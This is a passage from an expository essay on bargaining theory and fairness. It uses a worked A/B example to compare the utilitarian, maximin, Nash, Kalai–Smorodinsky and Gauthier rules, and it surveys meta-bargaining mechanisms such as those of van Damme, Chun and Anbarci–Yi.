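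Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone can reasonably have a painful operation this year to be healthier next year, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When society accepts a loss to B because A gains more, nobody compensates B. Harsanyi's chooser expects a utility of 5 from the permissive specification, but nobody will actually have that utility. The objection is a reason not to treat a society's total utility as if it were one person's good, but it doesn't show that the worst-off position should have absolute priority. Someone could accept the objection and still prefer the Nash rule or a guaranteed minimum.

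The philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed that arguments of this sort depend on what people could reasonably accept while living in society with full knowledge of who they are. He concluded that Rawls could do without the original position. Rawls thought the veil was still necessary, because people who knew all the particular facts would agree on only a few obvious cases.

### The harder comparison, with a guaranteed floor

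The argument from intolerable outcomes works against a utilitarian rule without limits. In the *Restatement*, Rawls separately considered a rival called restricted utility. It keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees everyone a minimum of resources, and maximises average utility within these limits. The guarantee removes the outcomes that nobody could accept, so the case for using the maximin rule no longer applies, and Rawls did not use it here.

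A floor on utility in the running example shows why this rival is difficult to beat. The parties maximise the sum of their utilities on the condition that neither falls below the floor:

| Floor | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Raising the floor from 1 to 3 triples B's utility and reduces the sum by only a tenth. When the floor rises again to 4, B gains one more unit and A loses two. Someone who worries about B under the utilitarian rule could reasonably stop at 3, which is also the Nash result. But the parties still have to agree on where to set the floor, and in this example their choice determines whether they get the utilitarian result, the maximin result or something in between.

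Rawls suspected in 1971 that people who set such a floor by intuition were unknowingly following the difference principle. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered that a floor could instead be based on what people need for a decent life. Rawls accepted the correction and revised his argument by distinguishing two ways the strains of commitment can become too great. People may grow resentful and ready to resist by force, or they may become cynical and withdraw from public life. He granted that a floor based on needs would prevent the first reaction but doubted that it would prevent the second. He thought the least advantaged would feel that they belong only if they could see that the greater wealth of others benefits them.

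Utilitarians can reply that an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so maximising average utility would reduce inequality even among people well above the minimum. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly redistribution weakens incentives to work and invest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an empirical question. Rawls allowed that the two approaches might set similar minimums in practice.

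Rawls thought that his case against unrestricted average utility was nearly conclusive for the basic liberties, but that his case against restricted utility was much less decisive. He also acknowledged that the difference principle had little public support, and laboratory groups have often voted for a floor instead. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends the difference principle against Johan Gustafsson's claim that parties behind the veil would not choose it. Rawls's case for going beyond a floor depends largely on whether people whose basic needs are met would still withdraw from a society that let others gain at their expense.

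## Gauthier's case for minimax relative concession

Unlike Harsanyi and Rawls, David Gauthier modelled morality on bargaining, without a veil of ignorance. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) explained the difference with a story about a party that Jane wants to attend only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely his father is to need him. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane does, each must predict a choice that depends on the other's predictions. Gauthier called Jane's choice parametric when Brian's plans don't depend on hers and strategic when they do. Behind a veil the choice is parametric, because one person could make it for everybody. Gauthier thought this was the wrong model for morality, which governs people who respond to one another.

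Gauthier's bargainers know their own abilities and interests, but he idealised them. They bargain before any society exists, so they bring only their natural assets, without any advantages institutions may have given them. They are also perfectly rational, so nobody gains by being better at haggling. The bargain is as hypothetical as Rawls's agreement, but Gauthier claimed that each person could see it as rational from their own standpoint. If rationality determines the outcome of such a bargain, the regress that Buchanan and Tullock described stops, because A and B no longer have to choose a rule.

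### Claims and concessions

The bargain has two stages. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below the starting point, which in the running example is (0, 0). A therefore claims 9 and B claims 6. No specification or lottery gives them both, so they have to make concessions. A party's relative concession is the share of its claimed gain that it gives up:

relative concession = (claim − offer) / (claim − starting point)

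Here the offer is the utility the party would get from the proposed agreement. A party that gets its whole claim concedes 0, and one that gains nothing concedes 1. The fraction does not depend on the units or the zero of anyone's utility scale. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

| Outcome | A concedes | B concedes | Larger concession |
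|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| (6, 3) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (36/7, 24/7) | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| (4, 4) | 5/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| (0, 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (36/7, 24/7), A gives up 27/7 of its 9 and B gives up 18/7 of its 6, so each concedes 3/7. At any other point on the frontier, one of them concedes more than 3/7. At the Nash point, (6, 3), B would concede 1/2 and A only 1/3.

A party that concedes 3/7 of its possible gain gets the other 4/7, so with two parties the principle selects the same point as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, provided that both rules use the same starting point. The principle also gives the same result whether the parties think in terms of gains or sacrifices. Nalebuff notes in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (2019) that Nash's axioms lead to one result if the parties measure gains from no agreement and to another if they measure sacrifices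 from an ideal. He shows that a rule giving the same result either way must choose a point between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the utilitarian one, when gains are scaled so that each party's largest is 1. In the running example this range includes both (36/7, 24/7) and (6, 3), so the requirement does not decide between them.

The economist Ken Binmore disputes Gauthier's argument for the principle. According to Binmore's account in *Social Contract II* (1988), Gauthier argues that every rational person wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect a concession from another rational person that they would not be willing to make themselves. At (6, 3), B could object to giving up half of its claim when A gives up only a third.

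### A starting point without coercion

The result also depends on where the bargain starts. Suppose B could seize servers that A now uses if there were no agreement, leaving A with −2 and B with 2. From that starting point, A could claim at most 7.5, because B would refuse anything below 2, and equal relative concessions would lead to (24/7, 30/7), or about (3.43, 4.29). B would get more from the agreement because it could have seized the servers, even though it never did.

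Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, excludes such advantages with a condition he calls the proviso, which forbids people to better themselves by making others worse off. He adapted it from Robert Nozick's interpretation of John Locke's requirement that people who take land for themselves leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier therefore rejects Buchanan's starting point, the outcome when people don't cooperate, because it can include what the strong take from the weak. He also rejects Harsanyi's, which is what the parties would get if they carried out their most effective threats. Under the proviso, A and B start from (0, 0) even if B could easily seize the servers.

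Hardin, in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's account a partial theory of distributive justice because it divides only the surplus from cooperation. People keep what they could have produced on their own, so someone with few natural assets starts with little and has no claim on what others could produce alone.

Whether B has a reason to accept the proviso is disputed. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, considers the argument that a starting point which rewarded seizure would encourage everyone to invest in attack and defence, leaving all worse off. He replies that the parties could avoid this waste without the proviso by starting from an estimate of what each would have seized using only native strength. Nobody would gain by arming, but the stronger party would still have an advantage. Binmore objects that Gauthier's reasons for the proviso look ad hoc, and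 that the starting point should follow from the parties' situation instead of being selected.

Gauthier also dismissed threats as idle because, he argued, rational parties would never carry them out. Binmore answers that the terms of an agreement depend on what would happen without one, even if rational parties always reach one. He shares Gauthier's worry about credibility, but thinks we should address it by working out which threats a party would have reason to carry out.

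### More than two parties

Suppose a third party, C, must also consent, and C gets 1 from any of the three specifications and 0 if there is no agreement. Every point on the frontier then gives C its whole claim, so none gives all three parties the same fraction of their largest gains. The parties could equalise the fractions only by wasting some of C's gain, which would not help A or B. Minimax relative concession avoids this waste because it minimises only the largest concession. It still gives A 36/7 and B 24/7, and C concedes nothing.

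In larger groups, someone might claim gains that others could produce without them. Gauthier wrote in 1986 that people should claim only gains from cooperation they take part in. According to Koons, Gauthier later tightened this limit, so that each person's claim must leave the others at least as well off as they would be if they cooperated without that person. Koons argues that as a group grows and each new member adds less, everyone's share approaches what they contribute, so disputes about the starting point and the bargaining rule matter less.

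Koons also describes a problem this limit does not solve. Three people choose among several schemes and cannot use lotteries. Any two of them could get 1 each without the third, and under the stricter limit each may claim 4. A scheme worth (2, 2, 2) gives everyone half their claim, while one worth (3, 3, 1.5) gives the third person only three eighths. The principle therefore selects the equal scheme.

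But suppose the first two people form a permanent bloc before negotiating. They start from 1 each, and they may claim 5 each because one available scheme is worth (5, 5, 0) and the third person would get nothing alone. The principle now selects the scheme worth (3, 3, 1.5), because it gives the bloc's members half of their possible gain, while the equal scheme gives them only a quarter. The third person loses because the other two combined, although nobody's abilities or interests have changed. Gauthier's bargainers negotiate as individuals, but if they are as rational as he assumes, they have a reason to form blocs first.

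### The party with less to lose gives way

Gauthier's main rival was an account that Harsanyi had developed from the work of the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. It predicts who will concede by asking which party is less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose A proposes (6, 3) and B proposes (36/7, 24/7). A can accept 36/7 for certain or hold out for 6 and risk getting nothing. If the probability of a breakdown is p, holding out is worth 6(1 − p), which equals 36/7 when p is 1/7. This is A's risk limit, the highest chance of a breakdown that A would accept in order to hold out. In general, a party's risk limit is

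(utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / (utility of own proposal − utility of disagreement)

B can accept 3 or hold out for 24/7. Its limit is (24/7 − 3)/(24/7) = 1/8. B concedes because this is lower than A's limit, which means B has less to lose from conceding relative to what it puts at risk.

The party with the lower risk limit always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains. Here B's proposal has a product of about 17.63 and A's has 18. The same test applies to each new round of proposals, so A never has to move from (6, 3), where the product is highest. The process therefore ends at the Nash point.

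Zeuthen's comparison uses the current proposals and the disagreement point, but not the 9 and the 6 that the parties first claimed. Gauthier measures every concession against those claims. In *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), he argues against Zeuthen's model and against Nash's axiom of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes such claims irrelevant. Under this axiom, removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the result.

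Minimax relative concession violates the axiom, as the running example can show. The principle selects (36/7, 24/7), a lottery between the strict and intermediate specifications. If the permissive specification becomes impossible, that lottery is still available, but A can now claim only 6, and equal concessions lead to (4, 4). If the parties instead discover an even more permissive specification worth (12, 0), A's claim rises to 12 and equal concessions lead to (6, 3). The Nash rule selects (6, 3) in all three cases.

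A defender of Gauthier can reply that a party with better possibilities does give up more when it settles for less. But then A benefits from proposing an extreme specification that it doesn't expect anyone to adopt, and B benefits from having that specification ruled out before the talks begin. Much of the argument between two stakeholders would then be about which options are feasible.

### Does rationality single out one principle?

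Gauthier asked whether rational bargaining has principles as universal as maximising expected utility. Binmore answers that it does not, because a bargaining problem has no definite solution until one knows how the parties negotiate. He follows the Nash program, which models the possible moves in a negotiation as a game and derives the result from each player's interests.

In one such game, devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns making proposals until one of them accepts. A utility received one round later is worth only a fraction d of its value now. A should offer B just enough to stop B from waiting to make its own proposal, and B should do the same for A. If A proposes (x, y) and B would propose (x′, y′), then y = d·y′ and x′ = d·x. Both proposals therefore have the same product, xy = x′y′. With d = 0.9 in the running example, A proposes about (6.11, 2.92). B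 accepts because its own proposal a round later, about (5.50, 3.25), would be worth no more to it now. As the rounds become shorter and d approaches 1, the two proposals converge on (6, 3).

This result assumes that A and B are equally patient. The less patient party does worse, and if A discounts the future at a rate one third higher than B, very short rounds lead to exactly (36/7, 24/7). So two rational parties can also reach the outcome that Gauthier derived from equal rationality when one is less patient than the other.

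The meaning of disagreement also depends on the procedure. Binmore distinguishes what the parties get while they are still negotiating, such as during a strike, from what they would get by leaving for good. Suppose B could leave and get 2, but both get 0 while the talks continue. In his analysis, B's outside option matters only if the agreement would otherwise give B less than 2. B already gets 3, so the result stays at (6, 3). If the outside option counted as the disagreement point, the result would move to (4, 4).

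The economist Hervé Moulin designed a game that does lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. The parties first bid probabilities, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other party accepts, a referee runs a lottery that carries out the proposal with the winning probability and otherwise leaves the parties with no agreement. If the other party refuses, it may make a counterproposal on the same terms. Binmore finds these rules unnatural and asks who would make the parties obey them. He also rejects Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom as a general account of bargaining.

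He has two further objections to Gauthier's reasoning. Everyone already knows what the opening claims must be, so announcing them conveys no information, and it is unclear why they should affect the result. He also thinks that "concession" changes meaning during the argument. In the formula, it is only a ratio, and a party that wants more utility wants a smaller ratio. But Gauthier says that rational people won't expect concessions from others that they would not make themselves. This assumes that equal ratios are equal sacrifices in some deeper sense, which Gauthier doesn't argue for.

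Binmore uses the Nash rule to predict what self-interested parties would settle for, and does not conclude that it is fair. He thinks ethical judgements require comparisons between people's utilities. His own theory of the social contract combines this kind of bargaining with an original position.

The philosopher David Braybrooke, criticising earlier versions of Gauthier's theory, doubted that any single principle was attractive enough to determine what bargain people would strike on entering a social contract. He also thought it hard to explain why people should respect others' maximum claims when they stand to lose by doing so. In the running example, A's claim of 9 gives B a reason to concede only if B already accepts that the most A could have had is relevant to what A should get. B could equally well point to how little B would get under the permissive specification.

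### Keeping to the terms

Even if A and B agreed on a principle, each might later do better by breaking the agreement. Gauthier illustrates this with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Both get $2 if they both show heads and $1 if they both show tails. If they differ, the one showing tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Each player does better by showing tails, whatever the other does, so two players who always maximise their own payoff get $1 each, while two who are disposed to show heads whenever they expect the other to do so get $2 each.

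Gauthier concluded that a rational person would adopt this cooperative disposition if people can recognise it in one another well enough. Binmore considers such commitments indefensible unless something enforces them. Announcing a commitment is different from making one, and he argues that without enforcement, people can agree only on terms that each will have an interest in keeping.

People also need a reason to hold out for fair terms instead of accepting any terms that leave them better off. Gauthier argued that those who accept any gain invite others to demand nearly everything. The legal theorists Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman pointed out that each person does best by accepting unfair deals too and relying on others to discourage greed by refusing them. Koons solves this problem by having fair-minded people also refuse to deal with anyone who tolerates unfair terms.

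This solution works for any standard of fairness that everyone shares. If A insists on the Nash point and B on equal relative concessions, they reach no agreement and both get 0. Once both have adopted the same standard, neither gains by abandoning it alone. Koons therefore treats the choice of standard as a coordination problem, in which people tend to settle on the standard that stands out, often because of historical precedent.

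He does argue for something close to Gauthier's principle. Cheating causes losses that are hard to predict, and whoever benefits least from an arrangement is the most likely to leave when these losses grow. A simple standard that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible should therefore be the most stable. This seems a better defence than the appeal to equal rationality, but it depends on how much cheating there is and who bears the losses.

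### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier eventually gave up trying to derive his principle from maximising rationality. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, Hurley follows this change through the later essays. In a 1996 essay, Gauthier still held that individual reflection destroys the bonds of traditional society before providing a basis for rebuilding them. In later essays, he treats practices such as friendship and promising as sources of reasons in their own right, alongside a person's own benefit.

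Gauthier broke decisively with his earlier view in essays such as *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013). There he argued that people who interact rationally cooperate to bring about an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome, instead of each making the best reply to what the others do. In the coin game, showing heads is therefore rational for two people who both accept the agreement, whereas in 1983 he had defended it as the result of an advantageous disposition. He kept the bargaining principle but renamed it maximin proportionate gain. Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory* reports that Moehler agrees that the orthodox theory of rational choice cannot justify this principle.

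The new theory does not settle the dispute between A and B either. Both (6, 3) and (36/7, 24/7) are Pareto optimal, so the choice between them depends on Gauthier's idea of fairness. By then he was claiming less for that idea. Hurley reports that Gauthier used his principle to specify what fairness requires, but argued more generally that any viable alternative must be relatively efficient and relatively fair. A defender of the Nash rule could accept that condition.

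## Meta-bargaining, in which the parties bargain through rival rules

Gauthier and the defenders of the Nash rule each tried to show that rational people would settle on one particular rule. Meta-bargaining instead assumes that the parties will keep disagreeing about the rule, and uses a fixed procedure, called a mechanism, to turn the rules they name into a single outcome. The economist Eric van Damme introduced the idea in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986).

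One can judge a mechanism in two ways, depending on why the parties name the rules they do. Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995), in *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, have in mind two people who each hold a view of what would be just and need a compromise when they differ. The mechanism should then have the properties of a good compromise, such as wasting nothing. But the parties may also name whichever rule serves them best. Naming a rule is then a move in a game, and the question is which pairs of rules form an equilibrium, where neither party could gain by naming a different rule.

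### Van Damme's procedure

A party's demand is the utility its own rule would give it. If the two rules select the same outcome, the parties get that outcome. If not, the procedure removes every outcome that gives either party more than its demand, and both parties apply their rules again to the remaining outcomes. These steps repeat as long as the rules disagree. If the demands approach a point that the parties can reach together, the parties get that point. If the demands never become compatible, both parties get their disagreement utilities.

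The cut is easy to accept because, if A says that the Nash rule is fair, A can hardly complain about getting no more than that rule would give it.

Suppose A names the Nash rule and B names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A's rule selects (6, 3), so A demands 6. B's rule selects (36/7, 24/7), so B demands 24/7, or about 3.43. The procedure removes all outcomes worth more than 6 to A or more than 24/7 to B. This lowers the largest possible gain from 9 to 6 for A and from 6 to 24/7 for B, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now equalises x/6 and y/(24/7). On the line y = 6 − x/2, these fractions are equal at (5.6, 3.2). B now demands only 3.2, so the procedure removes more outcomes.

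| Round | Nash result | Kalai–Smorodinsky result | A's demand | B's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) | (5.14, 3.43) | 6 | 3.43 |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (5.6, 3.2) | 6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (5.81, 3.10) | 6 | 3.10 |
| 4 | (6, 3) | (5.90, 3.05) | 6 | 3.05 |

If B demands c in one round, it demands 6c/(c + 3) in the next. The only positive demand this formula leaves unchanged is 3. B's demands approach 3, so the process tends to the Nash point.

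The Nash rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that Gauthier rejected. No cut in this example removes (6, 3), so the Nash rule keeps selecting it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result changes because it depends on each party's largest possible gain, and each cut reduces B's.

For the same reason, both parties naming the Nash rule is an equilibrium. Suppose A names it and B names a different rule. As long as B demands more than 3, the point (6, 3) remains available and A still demands 6. Any agreement that gives A 6 leaves B at most 3. If B demands less than 3, B gets less than 3. B therefore cannot improve on 3, and similarly A cannot get more than 6 when B names the Nash rule.

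If both parties name the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A gets about 5.14 but could get 6 by switching to the Nash rule, so this is not an equilibrium.

### Which rules the parties may name

Van Damme's theorem covers only rules that are Pareto optimal, scale invariant, symmetric and risk sensitive. A scale-invariant rule gives the same result whatever the units and zeros of the parties' utility scales. A symmetric rule gives both parties the same utility if the problem is the same from both sides. Under a risk-sensitive rule, a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk averse.

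*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, within this class, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Other rules can be equilibria in particular problems. For example, in a symmetric problem every rule in the class selects the same outcome, so it makes no difference which one the parties name.

The class of admissible rules is large. Van Damme also shows that their results form a connected set, one without gaps. Since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are both admissible, every frontier point between (5.14, 3.43) and (6, 3) is the result of some admissible rule.

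Risk sensitivity is the least familiar condition. In 1983, Wakker helped clarify how it relates to the others. A rule must be risk sensitive if it is Pareto optimal and scale invariant, leaves nobody below the disagreement point, and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A rule that lacks only this independence may not be risk sensitive, and he gives a continuous rule as a counterexample.

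The utilitarian and maximin rules fail scale invariance, because tripling B's utilities changes their results. Van Damme's theorem therefore has nothing to say about the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Running his procedure with these rules anyway shows how much depends on leaving them out:

| A names | B names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | tends to (6, 3) |
| Utilitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | tends to (9, 1) |
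| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin | tends to (4, 4) |
| Utilitarian | Nash | (0, 0), because the demands stay at 9 and 3 |
| Nash | Maximin | (0, 0), because the demands stay at 6 and 4 |

When A names the utilitarian rule and B names the Nash rule, the first cut limits A to 9 and B to 3. Both (9, 1) and (6, 3) survive this cut, and (9, 1) still has the largest sum while (6, 3) still has the largest product. So both parties repeat their demands, the caps never shrink, and no outcome gives both what they demand.

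In this example, a party that names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gets the result of the other party's rule, whichever of the three other rules that party names. The Nash rule shares this advantage with the utilitarian and maximin rules, because the results of all three stay the same when the procedure removes other outcomes. If the parties could name any rule, it would be an equilibrium for both to name the utilitarian rule, with the result (9, 1), or for both to name maximin, with the result (4, 4). B could not gain by switching rules in the first case, because B can get no more than 1 against an opponent who never stops demanding 9.

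Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that is Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. It is therefore the only rule in van Damme's class that satisfies independence. Van Damme also shows that a much weaker axiom, which he calls recursivity, can replace independence in singling out the Nash rule. But the result still depends in large part on the conditions a rule must meet to enter the class, and A, who would like to name the utilitarian rule, could fairly ask why it is excluded.

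Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different game that accepts every bargaining rule and any number of players and also leads to the Nash solution. In the running example, A could name the utilitarian rule and B could name maximin, but the game would still support (6, 3). Adding the third party C, who gets 1 from every specification, would not change what A and B get, because the product of all three gains would still be largest at the intermediate specification. Trockel's game avoids the complaint that the list of permitted rules is too short. A might still object that naming a rule is worth little if the game favours another one whatever A names.

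### When the demands are too modest

Van Damme's procedure can also waste utility. Suppose the parties swap rules, so that A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A then demands 36/7 and B demands 3. These demands are compatible, and the best outcome left after the cut is (36/7, 3). B could have had 24/7 without reducing A's utility, but the cut removed that outcome.

Self-interested parties would avoid this combination, since A could gain by naming the Nash rule. It matters more for people who sincerely hold these views, because they end up with less than they could have had even though each is trying to be fair. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, identifies this failure of Pareto optimality and proposes a modified mechanism that leads to the same conclusion about the Nash rule and has better properties as a compromise.

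### Mechanisms that favour other rules

The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism in 1988. In his version, the only rule that is an equilibrium in every problem is instead the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. His mechanism also fails Pareto optimality, and Naeve-Steinweg fixed this in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002) without changing that result. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), she had altered Chun's mechanism in another way, so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem. In the running example, that rule selects (4, 4), as maximin does.

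Another of her designs makes the parties' stated rules almost irrelevant. In *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), each party's unique dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the other party does, is to name the dictatorial rule that gives that party as much as possible. When both do so, the outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution.

One finds this solution by going halfway towards each party's largest gain and treating the result as a new disagreement point. In the running example, half of 9 and half of 6 give (4.5, 3). From there, A could get at most 6 and B at most 3.75, and going halfway towards these gives (5.25, 3.375), which is on the frontier. A and B would both have named rules that nobody could defend as fair, but the mechanism would still have produced a moderate compromise, entirely because of the averaging.

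### Raising the floor

Van Damme's procedure lowers the maximum utility each party can get. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, instead improve the disagreement point. At each stage of their Minimal Agreement Procedure, the new disagreement point gives each party the smaller of the two utilities that the named rules assign to it, because both rules grant the party at least that much. The stages repeat until the disagreement point approaches the frontier.

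The Nash rule gives A 6 and B 3, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 36/7 and B 24/7. The new disagreement point gives each party the smaller of its two utilities, so it is (36/7, 3). The frontier points better for both parties lie on the straight line between (36/7, 24/7) and (6, 3). Both rules select the midpoint of that line, (39/7, 45/14), or about (5.57, 3.21), so the parties agree after one step. Swapping who names which rule would make no difference, because the smaller utilities would be the same.

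This procedure rewards a party for naming a rule whose result does not move, although it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose A names the utilitarian rule and B keeps to Kalai–Smorodinsky. The utilitarian result is (9, 1) at every stage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result starts at (5.14, 3.43), moves to (7.13, 2.25) when the floor rises, then to (8.06, 1.62), and approaches (9, 1). A would get its favourite specification and B would lose, because only B's rule takes account of the rising floor.

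Marco, Peris and Subiza returned to the problem of compromise in 2012 with *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, which presents a procedure called Unanimous-Concession and examines which axioms it satisfies. The paper shows that the Nash solution emerges when the parties hold two egalitarian standards that are duals of each other. The Nash point can therefore be a compromise between parties even if neither proposed the Nash rule. This gives defenders of the rule a new argument, though only for parties who start from those two standards.

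### The same claims under three procedures

The related problem of bankruptcy shows most clearly how the procedure determines the result. A bankrupt firm's creditors are owed more in total than the money that is left. In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009) study three rules for dividing the money. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, up to their claim. The proportional rule divides the money in proportion to the claims. The equal-losses rule makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody receives less than zero. In their example, the claims are 49, 46 and 5, and there is 20 to divide.

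| Rule | Claim of 49 | Claim of 46 | Claim of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Proportional | 9.8 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Equal losses | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Each claimant does best under a different rule. Suppose each names that rule and they use Chun's diminishing-claims procedure, which replaces every claim with the highest award that any named rule gives that claimant. The claims become 11.5, 9.2 and 5. The equal-awards rule still gives 7.5, 7.5 and 5, but the equal-losses rule now gives 9.6, 7.3 and 3.1, which is much closer to the equal-awards division. Further rounds bring all three rules to that division, which gives the smallest claimant everything it asked for.

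Under the unanimous-concessions procedure, each claimant first receives the lowest award it would get under any named rule, and the rules are then applied to what remains. The first payments are 7.5, 7.5 and 0, which leaves 5. The equal-losses rule divides this into 4, 1 and 0, for totals of 11.5, 8.5 and 0. These totals are the same as before, whereas the other rules' totals have changed. The process ends at the equal-losses division, so the smallest claimant gets nothing. Under a third procedure, which hands out half the remaining money in each round in proportion to the claims, the same three rules lead to the proportional division.

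In all three procedures, one claimant can secure its favourite division by naming the corresponding rule, whatever the others name. Herrero and colleagues tested whether people notice this with 300 students at the University of Alicante. The students played in groups of three for 20 rounds of each procedure and lost money according to how far their awards fell short of their claims. Between 96% and 98% of the groups' results matched the rule that the procedure favours. Presenting the problem as a bank's bankruptcy, with a story suited to that rule, made hardly any difference. They write that choosing a procedure "may be equivalent to the choice of a particular rule".

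### Does the mechanism decide the dispute in advance?

The main objection to meta-bargaining follows directly from these results. Different mechanisms favour different rules, so a person who chooses the mechanism has in effect chosen the rule. For A and B, the options look like this:

| Mechanism | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's or Trockel's | 6 | 3 |
| Anbarci and Yi's, with Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky named | 5.57 | 3.21 |
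| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging | 5.25 | 3.38 |
| Chun's | 5.14 | 3.43 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's egalitarian version of Chun's | 4 | 4 |

A would rank these mechanisms from top to bottom, and B would rank them in reverse. Each could name a mechanism and let a further procedure choose between the two, but they would then disagree about that procedure, which repeats Buchanan and Tullock's regress one level higher.

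Small details of a procedure can change which rule wins. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (2014), Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn describe a negotiation in which the parties can revise their claims to reach a compromise or press them in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The negotiation leads to the Nash solution if the parties cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore get it by setting the seemingly minor policy on revisions.

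Researchers can also start from a rule and construct a game whose equilibrium is that rule's result. Peitler argues for relative utilitarianism and then provides such a game for it. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, do the same for a compromise rule of their own. In their game, two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. These games are useful to parties who have already agreed on a rule and want to carry it out without trusting each other. But if such a game exists for almost every rule, the fact that a rule has one is only weak evidence for it.

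Defenders can reply that the parties might have reasons to accept a mechanism that don't depend on who wins. It seems reasonable that nobody should get more than their own rule would give them, as van Damme requires, and just as reasonable that nobody should get less than both rules grant them, as Anbarci and Yi require. These principles lead to different results when the parties apply them repeatedly, but the first application of each restricts the frontier in the same way. With Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, van Damme's ceilings of 6 for A and 24/7 for B leave only the stretch from (36/7, 24/7) to (6, 3), and so do the floors of 36/7 for A and 3 for B. A and B could therefore agree to stay within that stretch before settling on a mechanism. They would then still have 0.86 of a unit for A and 0.43 for B in dispute.

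Steinerberger gives some support to the view that the remaining dispute is often small. By his measure of distance, the Raiffa solution also lies close to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and a rule Anbarci and Bigelow proposed in 1988 falls almost exactly on a shortest path between those two. If two stakeholders would accept any of these rules, they may do better to pick one at random than to spend months arguing about which to use.

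This reply depends on the parties naming rules whose results are already close. If A names the utilitarian rule and B names maximin, A's floor and ceiling are 4 and 9, and B's are 1 and 4. The remaining outcomes run from (4, 4) to (9, 1), and agreeing to stay within that range excludes only outcomes that are worse for A than maximin. Van Damme avoids the problem by not admitting these rules, but A and B would have to agree to exclude them, knowing which of them the exclusion hurts.

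Herrero and colleagues also tried a procedure that favours no rule. Each player named a rule. Players in the majority received what their rule gave them, and anyone else received nothing and paid a small fine. Everyone naming the same rule was an equilibrium, whichever rule it was. When the problem was presented with a bankruptcy story, all three players agreed on the proportional rule in 55% of the first ten rounds and 89% of the last ten. Without a story, the figures were 28% and 66%. They hardly ever agreed on either of the other rules. The proportional rule was the second-best option for the largest and smallest claimants, who gradually gave up their favourites and joined the middle claimant in naming it.

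The students succeeded because they had an obvious middle option and 20 rounds in which to find it. The procedure gave them a reason to agree on something, but the idea of dividing in proportion came from outside it. A and B have no obvious middle option, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both lie between their favourites and either could reasonably be seen as the natural compromise.

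## Cooperation between parties who keep different rules

A and B may never agree on a rule, or even on a mechanism for turning the rules they name into one outcome. If that ends the talks, both get 0. Several proposals are meant to reduce this loss while letting each party keep its own idea of fairness.

### Taking less without rewarding the other side

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a proposal in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Like Gauthier, he wanted people to refuse terms that would encourage greed, but without losing every deal with someone whose idea of fairness differs slightly from theirs. He proposed accepting less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for it.

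His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one player thinks (12, 12) is fair and the other thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player accepted (11, 13), it would reward the second for its view. But both can accept (10, 11), because it gives each player less than the other thinks is fair for it. The first gets 10 instead of 11, and the second gets 11 instead of 12.

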